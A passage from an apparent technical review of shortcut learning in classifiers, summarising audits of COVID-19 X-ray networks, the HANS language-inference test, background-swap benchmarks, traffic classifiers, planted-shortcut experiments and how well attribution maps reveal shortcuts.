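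Li and colleagues reply that for mild shifts, such as noisy images or scans from another hospital, people usually want a classifier that keeps working rather than one that rejects the input. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to be uncertain about unrelated images, it detected most novel classes better, but its accuracy on images with covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss coincidentally correct answers in the training region. Nearly every cow there stands on grass, so nearly all of the ground classifier's correct answers are coincidental, but the detector would correctly accept all those photographs as familiar.

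## Audits of trained classifiers on new and rearranged data

When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cow on grass, it may have used the cow or the grass. In an audit, researchers can often tell which by testing the trained classifier, without changing it, on photographs they find or build in which the animal is not on its usual background. If accuracy drops when the suspected shortcut stops matching the label, some of the classifier's earlier right answers probably depended on that shortcut.

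### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) tested whether such networks recognised the disease or only the source of the image. Many training sets combined positive X-rays from one source with negative X-rays from another, so every systematic difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

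The auditors tested replicas they had built from the researchers' published instructions, because the researchers had not published the trained networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on new X-rays from both. The first dataset imitated the published datasets. Its 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and its positive cases came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites. In the second dataset, both negative and positive X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 from one hospital and 1,596 from a COVID-19 collection covering several hospitals.

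| Training data | AUROC on the same sources | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing when the source changed. Simpler classifiers showed the same drop. Some patients in Valencia may have tested positive without visible signs of disease, which would make the second dataset harder. To test this explanation, the auditors relabelled its X-rays so that only those with signs noted by a radiologist counted as positive, but the drop remained.

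The auditors first made attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer, to find out what the networks used. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted arrows, image edges or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The auditors then swapped these side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive images. The table shows the networks' outputs converted into probabilities.

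| Change to the X-ray | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the other marker | 0.99995 | 0.988 |
| Negative X-ray receives the other marker | 0.000001 | 0.498 |
| Negative X-ray has its shoulders moved | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

For comparison, the auditors made 1,000 changes of the same size to random patches of each image. At most four of these had a larger effect than swapping the marker or the shoulders, so both features clearly influenced the networks. However, none of the three swaps moved the probability across 0.5, so no answer changed at that cut-off. The swaps therefore don't show that any answer depended on the altered feature alone, though several shortcuts together might still have determined it.

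The auditors also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label. But the networks had changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so these reversals can't be used to tell sound answers from coincidental ones either.

### Shortcuts that recur at other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the AUROC of 0.76 on the other dataset overstates the networks' real skill, because some shortcuts are present in both datasets. For example, the position of the patient differed between the positive and negative sources in a similar way in each. A network that had learned this difference could use it to give correct answers at new hospitals.

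The auditors also trained networks to predict a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. These networks had AUROCs of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore recognise either feature at a new hospital and perform better by using it wherever it happened to be associated with the disease.

The paper concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This inference is reasonable, but the experiments show which shortcuts were available at the other hospitals, not how many right answers depended on them there. A feature that appears in both datasets may also lower accuracy. In Valencia, the beam entered from the front in 58% of the X-rays in the COVID-19 collection and 5% of the others. In the first dataset, the figures were 26% and 40%. A network that had learned in Valencia to associate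 this view with COVID-19 would have been misled by it in the first dataset.

The chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, is another shortcut likely to recur. A classifier that detects the drain will often be right, but only about patients whom a doctor has already treated. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell on two large X-ray collections after the researchers excluded images with drains. Part of the fall may be due to untreated patients having smaller, less visible collapses, rather than to the loss of the shortcut.

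An audit can also examine the data before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If a detective can tell a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes this test could still contain shortcuts for which no one has built a detective.

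The faulty networks probably affected few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed one of the published models.

### Word overlap in language inference

Auditors of language models can write their test cases from scratch. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did so in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to build HANS, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, had learned three rules by which a sentence implies certain others that share its words.

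| What the rule assumes a sentence implies | Pair where the rule is right | Pair where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The judge was paid by the actor. The actor paid the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. The actor paid the judge. |
| Any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. The lawyer danced. |
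| Any complete clause or phrase in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. The actor slept. |

MNLI gave models good reason to learn these rules. It contained 2,158 pairs that supported the first rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The rules give the right answer on half of the 30,000 pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. A model that follows the rules therefore scores 50% overall, the same as a model that guesses, and telling the two apart requires scoring each half separately.

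The audit covered four models, including BERT, then one of the best available. All four had scored well on ordinary MNLI test pairs, where BERT got 84% right. On HANS, they were almost always right when the rules worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the rules failed. Most likely, nearly all their right answers when the rules worked were coincidental.

Results varied more within each half. When the first sentence was "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", BERT correctly rejected "The actor saw the doctor" and similar conclusions 39% of the time. It never rejected a conclusion that only swapped the subject and object. SPINN, a model that receives each sentence's grammatical structure as input, did worse than BERT on the traps based on complete clauses but better than the other two models. It got the fewest of the matching easy pairs right. On a benchmark containing only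 those easy pairs, SPINN would therefore have ranked below two models that relied more on the shortcut.

People did not show this imbalance. Paid online participants averaged 75% accuracy on pairs where the conclusion followed and 77% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Most of the retrained models did very well on HANS, so the old training data had been a large part of the problem. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the additions, BERT got 0% on passive sentences whose conclusions did follow. The additions still included many passive sentences whose conclusions didn't follow, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them, answering "does not follow" for any passive sentence.

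The results for the four models are now of historical interest, but the two smallest models in the 2026 study of System 1 models, described earlier, still failed most of one group of HANS traps. Larger models were better calibrated on HANS. A high score from a current model may not show that it has learned the underlying grammar, because HANS has been public since 2019 and the retraining experiment suggests that a model trained on its templates can do well without learning that grammar.

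### Objects on new backgrounds

The closest equivalent for photographs is the backgrounds challenge that Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can themselves cause errors. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this by making two versions of each image, one with a background from an image of the same class and one with a background from an image of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures how much a network depends on the background's class. The table shows the networks with the smallest and largest differences.

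| Network | Original image | Background from the same class | Background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Largest difference | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% |

The first network lost 14 percentage points when the new background came from the same class and another 6 when it came from a random class. Without the same-class control, an auditor would have attributed all 20 points to the background's class. Across all the networks, the gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds was 6 to 14 points for those trained on the full ImageNet collection and 13 to 22 for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on ImageNet helped. They tried finer classes and more images, but neither had much effect.

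The study also came unusually close to counting coincidentally right answers. The researchers compared a network's answer on each test image with its answer after they pasted the object onto a random background. The network classified about 35% of the images correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. Pasting itself caused some of these errors, so the figure probably overstates how often the network's answer depended on the background's class.

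The count also depends on which background replaces the original. When Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading one, they found a background that made the network predict the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. The same right answer can therefore count as coincidental with the worst available background but not with a typical one. The typical background is usually more relevant to someone deploying a classifier, unless an opponent can choose the background.

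Training on images with random backgrounds reduced the problem, raising accuracy on such images by 17 points but lowering it somewhat on the originals. Xiao and colleagues do not consider every use of the background a fault, since people also rely on context when an object is blurred or partly hidden.

Among the networks tested in 2020, the more accurate ones were better at recognising a class from the background alone, but also less easily misled by a wrong background. The percentages from those tests are therefore a poor guide to today's more accurate networks. Researchers still use similar images. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), for example, places cut-out objects on black, white or random-noise backgrounds to measure how well models recognise an object without a scene around it. Using three backgrounds helps to show whether a result depends on a particular one.

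### Addresses in network traffic

Some classifiers identify the app or malware behind encrypted internet traffic. They can't read the encrypted content, so they use features such as packet sizes, timing and the addresses of the computers involved. An address may identify an app perfectly in one dataset but be useless after the app moves to another server.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for such shortcuts in 19 public datasets. They began with the data instead of a classifier, and ranked every packet field by how much it reveals about the label. Their measure starts from mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*), the reduction in uncertainty about label *Y* from knowing field *X*. A field with a different value in every packet would score highly on this measure just by chance, so they used an adjusted version:

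AMI = (*I* − *E*[*I*]) / (max(*H*(*X*), *H*(*Y*)) − *E*[*I*]).

*E*[*I*] is the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled at random, and *H* measures the uncertainty in the field or the label. A score near 0 means the field is no more informative about the label than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means the field and label determine each other.

Addresses and port numbers, which identify the two ends of a connection, ranked near the top in all three kinds of task. A person still had to judge which high-ranking fields were shortcuts, because a valid feature can also score high. The ranking can also miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of bits. If the label depends on whether two bits differ, each bit alone may score 0 even though together they determine the label.

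The researchers then hid suspicious fields from two classifiers on six of the datasets. The table gives the accuracy of NetMamba, a neural network, with all fields and with some replaced by zeros.

| Dataset | All fields | No addresses or ports | No server names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN traffic) | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
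| SurfsharkVPN (VPN traffic) | 96.2% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 37.9% |

Hiding addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both classifiers, NetMamba and a decision tree, on all six datasets. Wang and colleagues state that removing server names also lowered accuracy consistently, but by their own figures, it raised NetMamba's accuracy on three datasets.

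Small drops in the table don't prove that a classifier hardly used addresses. It may get the same information from another field when the address is missing, as with the classifier that accepts either a cow's body or grass. The experiment also tested accuracy only within each dataset, so it didn't measure how many answers would fail on a different network.

Wang and colleagues compared traffic from two networks, a fast, stable one and a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of TCP window size, the amount of data a device is ready to receive, differed far more between the networks than the distribution of packet length (a divergence of 2.36 against 0.06). A classifier that had learned typical window sizes on the first network could easily fail on the second. The paper doesn't recommend removing such fields everywhere, because they can be useful where the network never changes.

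### Test sets that leave the shortcut useful

New data expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them. Suppose one classifier identifies animals only by the ground they stand on, and another uses only body shape and is right 85% of the time everywhere. In a region where 90% of animals stand on their usual ground, the ground classifier is 90% accurate and looks better. It scores lower than the shape classifier only when that share drops below 85%. An OOD test set from that region would reward answers that are right by coincidence, even if all its photographs came from a new camera on another continent.

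Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many OOD benchmarks have this fault because the shortcut remains useful in their test data. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) makes a related criticism of WILDS, NICO and MetaShift, three widely used benchmarks. They group images by place, time or setting, but don't deliberately break or reverse the link between setting and label. For instance, the test images in a WILDS satellite task come from later years than the training images, but the relation between region and label need not reverse.

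Lynch and colleagues used an image generator to build a benchmark that breaks the link between breed and background. It contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In one version, most training bulldogs are in a jungle and most training dachshunds are on a mountain. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on a mountain, and the other breeds also swap backgrounds. A classifier that had learned only the training pairings would get every test image wrong.

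A network trained in the ordinary way got 66% of these test images right, compared with 25% for guessing. Those right answers can't have come from the usual pairing of breed and background. Accuracy was 47% in a harder version, where two breeds shared two backgrounds in training and swapped them with the other two breeds in the test. But the images are synthetic and might contain patterns from the image generator that real photographs lack.

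### Accuracy on the line

Baek and colleagues relied on a pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on familiar data. The pattern suggests that improving a model on familiar data will also improve it on shifted data, but it doesn't show that the model reaches its answers soundly. If a shortcut works on both kinds of data, learning it better can raise both accuracies.

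The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also become negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this happened when some training labels were wrong, the model fitted every training label anyway, and the inputs contained features irrelevant to the task. Shortcuts can contribute to the third condition, because a model that relies on an easy shortcut may learn little from the proper features.

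Sanyal and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five, using digits whose colour was correlated with their label. They changed some training labels at random and trained each network until it fitted all the labels. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits for which colour was a weaker clue. Networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new digits when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on them when many were wrong.

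The researchers repeated the test with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in which region was correlated with the label. The line sloped downward among networks that had fitted randomly changed labels exactly. It sloped upward, as usual, when the labels were correct, and also when the networks had not fitted all the wrong labels, though that trend was weaker. The regional shortcut was present even with correct labels, so an upward line is no evidence that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

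A theorem for linear classifiers helps to explain the reversal. Suppose a classifier uses *n* irrelevant features, with weights between *τ* and *M* in size, and a shift changes only those features. Let *γ* measure how strongly the average shift pushes against the weights, *σ* the random variation in the shift, and *C* the largest score the classifier gives to any input before the shift. If *C* is at most *τγn*, an input with a positive score becomes negative with probability at least

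1 − *e*^(−*Γ*), where *Γ* = *n*(*τγ* − *C*/*n*)² / (2*σ*²*M*²).

For example, suppose *τ*, *M* and *σ* are 1, *γ* is 0.5 and *C* is 10. The guaranteed minimum chance of a reversal is then 12% with 25 irrelevant features, 89% with 50 and above 99.9% with 100. A classifier can use such features to memorise wrong labels, and a larger training set with the same error rate contains more of them. In simulations, adding data therefore improved accuracy on familiar inputs but lowered it on shifted ones.

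### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers also use shortcut benchmarks to compare training methods meant to prevent shortcut learning. These benchmarks usually report worst-group accuracy, which in a task of telling cows from camels might be the accuracy on images of cows on sand. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that different benchmarks' rankings of the methods often conflict. In previously published scores, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of images of objects in varied settings.

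Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar difficulty. To measure that difficulty, they trained one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, and computed

*K* = log(*P*_reweighted / *P*_ordinary),

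where each *P* is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels of the worst test group. A high *K* means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the shortcut is a major source of difficulty.

*K* was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The low value suggests that NICO++ is difficult for reasons other than shortcuts, which may explain why methods rank differently on it. A method that does well on NICO++ may be better at recognising objects in general but rely no less on their surroundings.

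ImageNetBG, a benchmark based on the unmodified photographs from Xiao and colleagues' collection, failed all three requirements. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups was only 0.65 percentage points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. This doesn't undermine the original backgrounds challenge, which measures how accuracy changes when the background does. Computing *K* requires labels for the shortcut, and *K* can be low because reweighting failed to remove a shortcut that another method would have removed.

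### Finding unusual contexts in existing photographs

Results from images with pasted objects or generated dogs may not apply to ordinary photographs. Madras and Zemel, in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, avoid this problem by searching existing collections for objects in unusual contexts. Their benchmark, NOOCH, uses COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined both objects and background materials such as grass and sky. The classifier predicts whether a particular object is present.

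NOOCH treats *C* as a context cue for object *Y* if, in training images that contain *Y*, *C* covers much more of the picture on average:

*A*(*C*, *Y*) = *E*[Area(*C*) − Area(*Y*) | *Y* is present] > 0.05.

If grass covers 40% of the average cow photograph and cows cover 15%, the difference is 25 percentage points, so grass is a cue for cows. A "hard positive" is an image that contains the object but at most a small area of any of its cues, such as a cow indoors. A "hard negative" contains a large area of a cue but not the object, such as an empty meadow. The published examples use 10% of the image as the boundary between a small and a large area.

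A second method uses the captions that people wrote for each photograph. A language model turns each image's captions into a vector, and the method compares it with the average vector for training images that contain the object. An image of a cow whose captions are unlike those of other cow photographs counts as a hard positive. The two methods can select different photographs. The first counts the inside of an aeroplane as a hard positive for "aeroplane" because no sky is visible, while the second can select an odd scene with plenty of sky.

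Madras and Zemel trained classifiers for 171 objects and materials. Nearly all had a higher average loss, a measure of error that also accounts for confidence, on hard positives and hard negatives than on other images of the same kind. They built the final benchmark from the 12 tasks with the largest increases under the first method, including cow, boat and surfboard.

These images occur naturally, but the comparison is less controlled than a swap test. Cows away from grass may also be harder to see, so extra errors on them don't prove that a classifier relied on the grass. A classifier that gets a hard positive right may still have used another shortcut, such as a fence or a feeding trough that nobody had outlined.

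### From groups of answers to single answers

An audit with matched pairs of inputs can establish a minimum number of coincidentally right answers. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right before a clean background swap and 60 right afterwards. At least 30 of its original right answers depended on the background, or 40 if the swap also turned all 10 original errors into right answers. By the same reasoning, the weakest network in the backgrounds challenge classified at least 22% of the images correctly with a background from the same class but incorrectly with a random one.

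Without matched pairs, there is weaker evidence about which right answers were coincidental. The X-rays from another hospital show different patients, so no one can tell which right answers at the first hospital would have changed. HANS gives nearly conclusive evidence about a whole group of answers when a model is right on almost every easy pair and wrong on almost every trap. But BERT was right on 39% of one type of trap, and HANS doesn't show which of its answers on the corresponding easy pairs were sound.

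If an experimenter replaces an image's background and the classifier's answer changes, the classifier may have relied on the original background, but the new background may also be misleading or badly pasted. Repeating the swap with several backgrounds, including some from images of the original class, would help separate these causes, but it takes more work for each answer.

Auditors can also miss a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. A large drop in performance at a new hospital can reveal that something is wrong without identifying the feature responsible, but a shortcut that works equally well at both hospitals causes no drop. Looking closely at a few cases may not reveal the shortcut either. Janizek, one of the X-ray auditors, told the Allen School that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many images.

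## Experiments with planted shortcuts

When an audit finds no shortcut, either the classifier has none or the audit missed one. Researchers can separate these possibilities by planting a shortcut. They train one network on ordinary data and another on the same data with a shortcut added, such as a hospital tag pasted onto every X-ray of one class. They then test whether the audit method distinguishes the two networks.

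### The spurious score

A network may not learn the planted shortcut, so researchers first check whether it has. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three shortcuts, each in a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. To compute their spurious score, they added the shortcut to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then recorded the share that switched to the shortcut's class. They called a network "spurious" if its score for a planted shortcut was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

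A high score shows that the shortcut is enough to produce an answer, but an answer is right by coincidence only if the classifier would not have given it without the shortcut. Suppose grass is the shortcut for "cow", and the new region has 400 photographs of cows on grass, 100 of cows on sand and 400 of camels on sand. The animal is clearly visible in every photograph.

| Rule for answering "cow" | Spurious score for grass | Right answers about cows on grass that fail on sand |
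|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1 | 400 |
| Cow's body | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.2 | 400 |

The "either" classifier has the highest possible score, yet none of its right answers about cows on grass are coincidental. The "both" classifier answers "camel" on all 500 photographs with sand, and adding grass changes its answer only on the 100 that show cows. Its score is low, although all 400 of its right answers about cows are coincidental. To count coincidental right answers, an experimenter has to remove the shortcut from images that contain it.

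### How few examples are enough

A shortcut can be extremely rare in the training data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a handful of images from one class, in collections of 50,000 or 60,000 training images. Their spurious score is the share of test images *x* for which

*f*_c(*x* with the pattern) − *f*_c(*x*) > *ε*,

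where *f*_c is the probability that the network gives to the class with the planted pattern. They set *ε* to one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes.

One to three examples could raise this score substantially. With the strongest random-noise pattern, it rose significantly between zero and three examples in all six combinations of image collection and class. Noise spread over the whole image was generally easier to learn than a small mark in one place. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, and on handwritten digits it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks, so a standard test would not have exposed the shortcut.

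This score measures changes in probability, though, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.15 counts even if the answer stays the same. Changing the answers took more examples. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy began to fall noticeably once the training data contained about 10 to 100 examples with the pattern.

The researchers also tested natural settings, such as autumn, as shortcuts. They removed every training photograph with a given setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, significantly changed how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that kind. An attacker can deliberately plant a pattern in the same way. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

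### Feature attribution, step by step

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the classifier's score for a class. For an image, the numbers form a heat map like those DeGrave and colleagues made for chest X-rays. One widely used method, integrated gradients, has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, often an all-black image.
2. Make a series of images that change gradually from the baseline into the real image.
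3. For each image in the series, calculate how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes. This rate is the pixel's gradient.
4. Average each pixel's gradients and multiply the result by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value.

For pixel *i* of image *x*, with baseline *b* and class score *S*, this gives

(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*.

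Vandenburgh's formula gives the classifier's score as *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *x* is 1 for a cow's body and *y* is 1 for grass. The baseline is a camel on sand, for which both are 0. At a fraction *α* of the way from the baseline to a cow on grass, the gradient is 1 + 0.3*α* for the body and 0.3*α* for the ground. Over the whole path, these average 1.15 and 0.15, which add up to 1.3, the score for a cow on grass.

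These attributions don't depend on the classifier's cut-off, even though its answer is sound at the earlier cut-off of 0.5 and right only by coincidence at 1.2. Feature attribution examines a single prediction, but it measures how much each feature contributes to a score, not whether the answer would change without that feature.

Among the other methods, the plain gradient method uses only the real image, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of it. Guided backpropagation traces the score backwards through the network and discards negative signals on the way.

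### Testing the maps on birds and dogs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) tested 15 attribution methods on a network that distinguished birds from dogs. In training, all the birds were against a sky and all the dogs were in front of a bamboo forest. The network sorted backgrounds with no animals in them into the matching classes 97% of the time, so the background alone was enough to determine its answer.

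The researchers compared each method's map with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, an index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. The researchers also used a second ideal map, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the same scene without an animal. All 15 methods then scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad, one of the two SmoothGrad variants, scored highest at 0.98. The methods did respond to the planted background, but their ranking depended heavily on the choice of ideal map.

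Two further tests in the study show that a convincing map can be misleading. In the first, the researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, and guided backpropagation and several related methods still produced almost the same maps. In the second, they gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to one trained on handwritten digits, for which the pictures were out-of-distribution. The plain gradient maps from the two networks had a visual similarity of 0.70, although their rankings of the pixels by importance were essentially uncorrelated. A network that never learned the relevant classes can therefore produce a sensible-looking map of an unfamiliar input.

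### When the auditor doesn't know the shortcut

In the 2020 experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. The 2022 study tested what happens when researchers don't know where to look. Its networks estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis, or recognised dog breeds. The table shows how closely four methods' maps matched an ideal map that marked only the hospital tag. Every test image contained the tag, but only the spurious networks had learned to use it.

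| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to mark it when the network did not. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little reason to conclude that the network relied on it. On the dogs, the plain gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the normal network than for the one that used the tag. Results for the stripes were similar. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

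To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues made maps of images without it and compared the maps from the two networks. Very similar maps would give the auditor no warning. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, a level the researchers consider weak. Even when the maps differ, though, the difference doesn't point to a tag that is missing from the image, and an auditor in a hospital would not have a normal network for comparison.

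The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, concept activation, tests whether a class depends on a feature that the auditor names. The auditor collects images with the feature, finds the direction in the network's internal activations that best separates them from other images, and measures how the class score responds to a small step in that direction. The result describes the feature's influence on the class, not on a single prediction. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, the method detected both with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it had difficulty with the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly.

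Training-point ranking explains a single prediction by listing the training images that most affected it. For a test image with the planted shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images also contained the shortcut if the network had learned it than if it hadn't. This held even for the blur. But an auditor would have to choose a test image with the shortcut and notice what the training images had in common.

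### What people concluded from explanations

Both studies also asked people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sold such classifiers. They saw photographs, the classifier's answers and attribution maps from one of three methods. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one with a planted background shortcut. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both classifiers.

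Most participants noticed that the second classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly, mainly because the answers were visibly wrong, a clue that is missing when a shortcut produces right answers. For example, a classifier trained with some wrong labels received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1.

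The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some were told about possible shortcuts and the others were not. The table gives their median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
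| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious about the spurious classifier, but only those who saw concept activation and knew about possible shortcuts rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Training-point ranking produced the same median for both classifiers, so the caution it caused did not help people tell them apart. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects but are unreliable for discovering an unknown one.

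### Features shared by right and wrong answers

Newer methods try to find the suspect feature automatically. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) is based on the idea that the same shortcut may lead to both right and wrong answers. For example, a classifier that relies on the ground labels both a cow on grass and a camel on grass "cow" because both photographs show grass.

ShortcutProbe uses labelled examples that were not part of the training data. For each class, it collects examples that the network assigned to the class correctly and incorrectly. It then looks for a small set of directions in the network's internal features that is enough, without the rest, to produce that answer for both groups. If the columns of a matrix *A* hold the directions and *v* is an example's features, the part that lies along them is

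*s* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*.

The researchers search for an *A* that keeps *s* close to *v* and lets the network's last layer give the same answer from *s*. They then retrain the last layer to classify correctly from *v* but badly from *s*.

On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 80.3% to 90.8%, about the same as an existing retraining method (90.3%). On photographs of faces, where hair colour correlated with gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 83.4%. On chest X-rays, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%.

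Retraining still helped when Zheng and colleagues used random directions, so these gains don't establish that the method found the right shortcuts. Right and wrong answers can also share a legitimate but ambiguous feature, such as the outline of an animal lying down. ShortcutProbe evaluates features inside a model and can't separate a class's coincidentally right answers from its sound ones, because it searches for directions that reproduce all of them.

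### Tracing an answer to pixels in the training data

A map of the test image cannot highlight a shortcut that is missing from it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore made maps of the training images. Their method explains a single prediction in two stages. For the test image and each training image, it first calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on that image. The similarity between the two changes is

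*S* = cos(∇*L*(test), ∇*L*(train)),

where *L* is the error and ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the weights. If *S* is positive, a training step on the training image should also reduce the error on the test image. If *S* is negative, the step should increase it. The second stage measures how *S* responds to each pixel of the training image, which gives the map.

The researchers trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, an ordinary attribution map highlighted the sheep, while the new method highlighted the red square in an influential training image.

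They also checked the maps numerically on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 pairs of training and test images. For each pair, they kept only the map's top-ranked 20% of pixels in the training image and trained the network on those pixels for one step. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically significant at 70%.

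In the sheep example, the method explains a wrong answer. Bacha and George did not test it on answers that were right by coincidence, though their experiment probably produced some. No test image had a red square, so the network may have labelled some cows correctly only because the square was missing. Maps of those cow photographs could not show that, but maps of the training images might.

### Editing the suspected words out of a text

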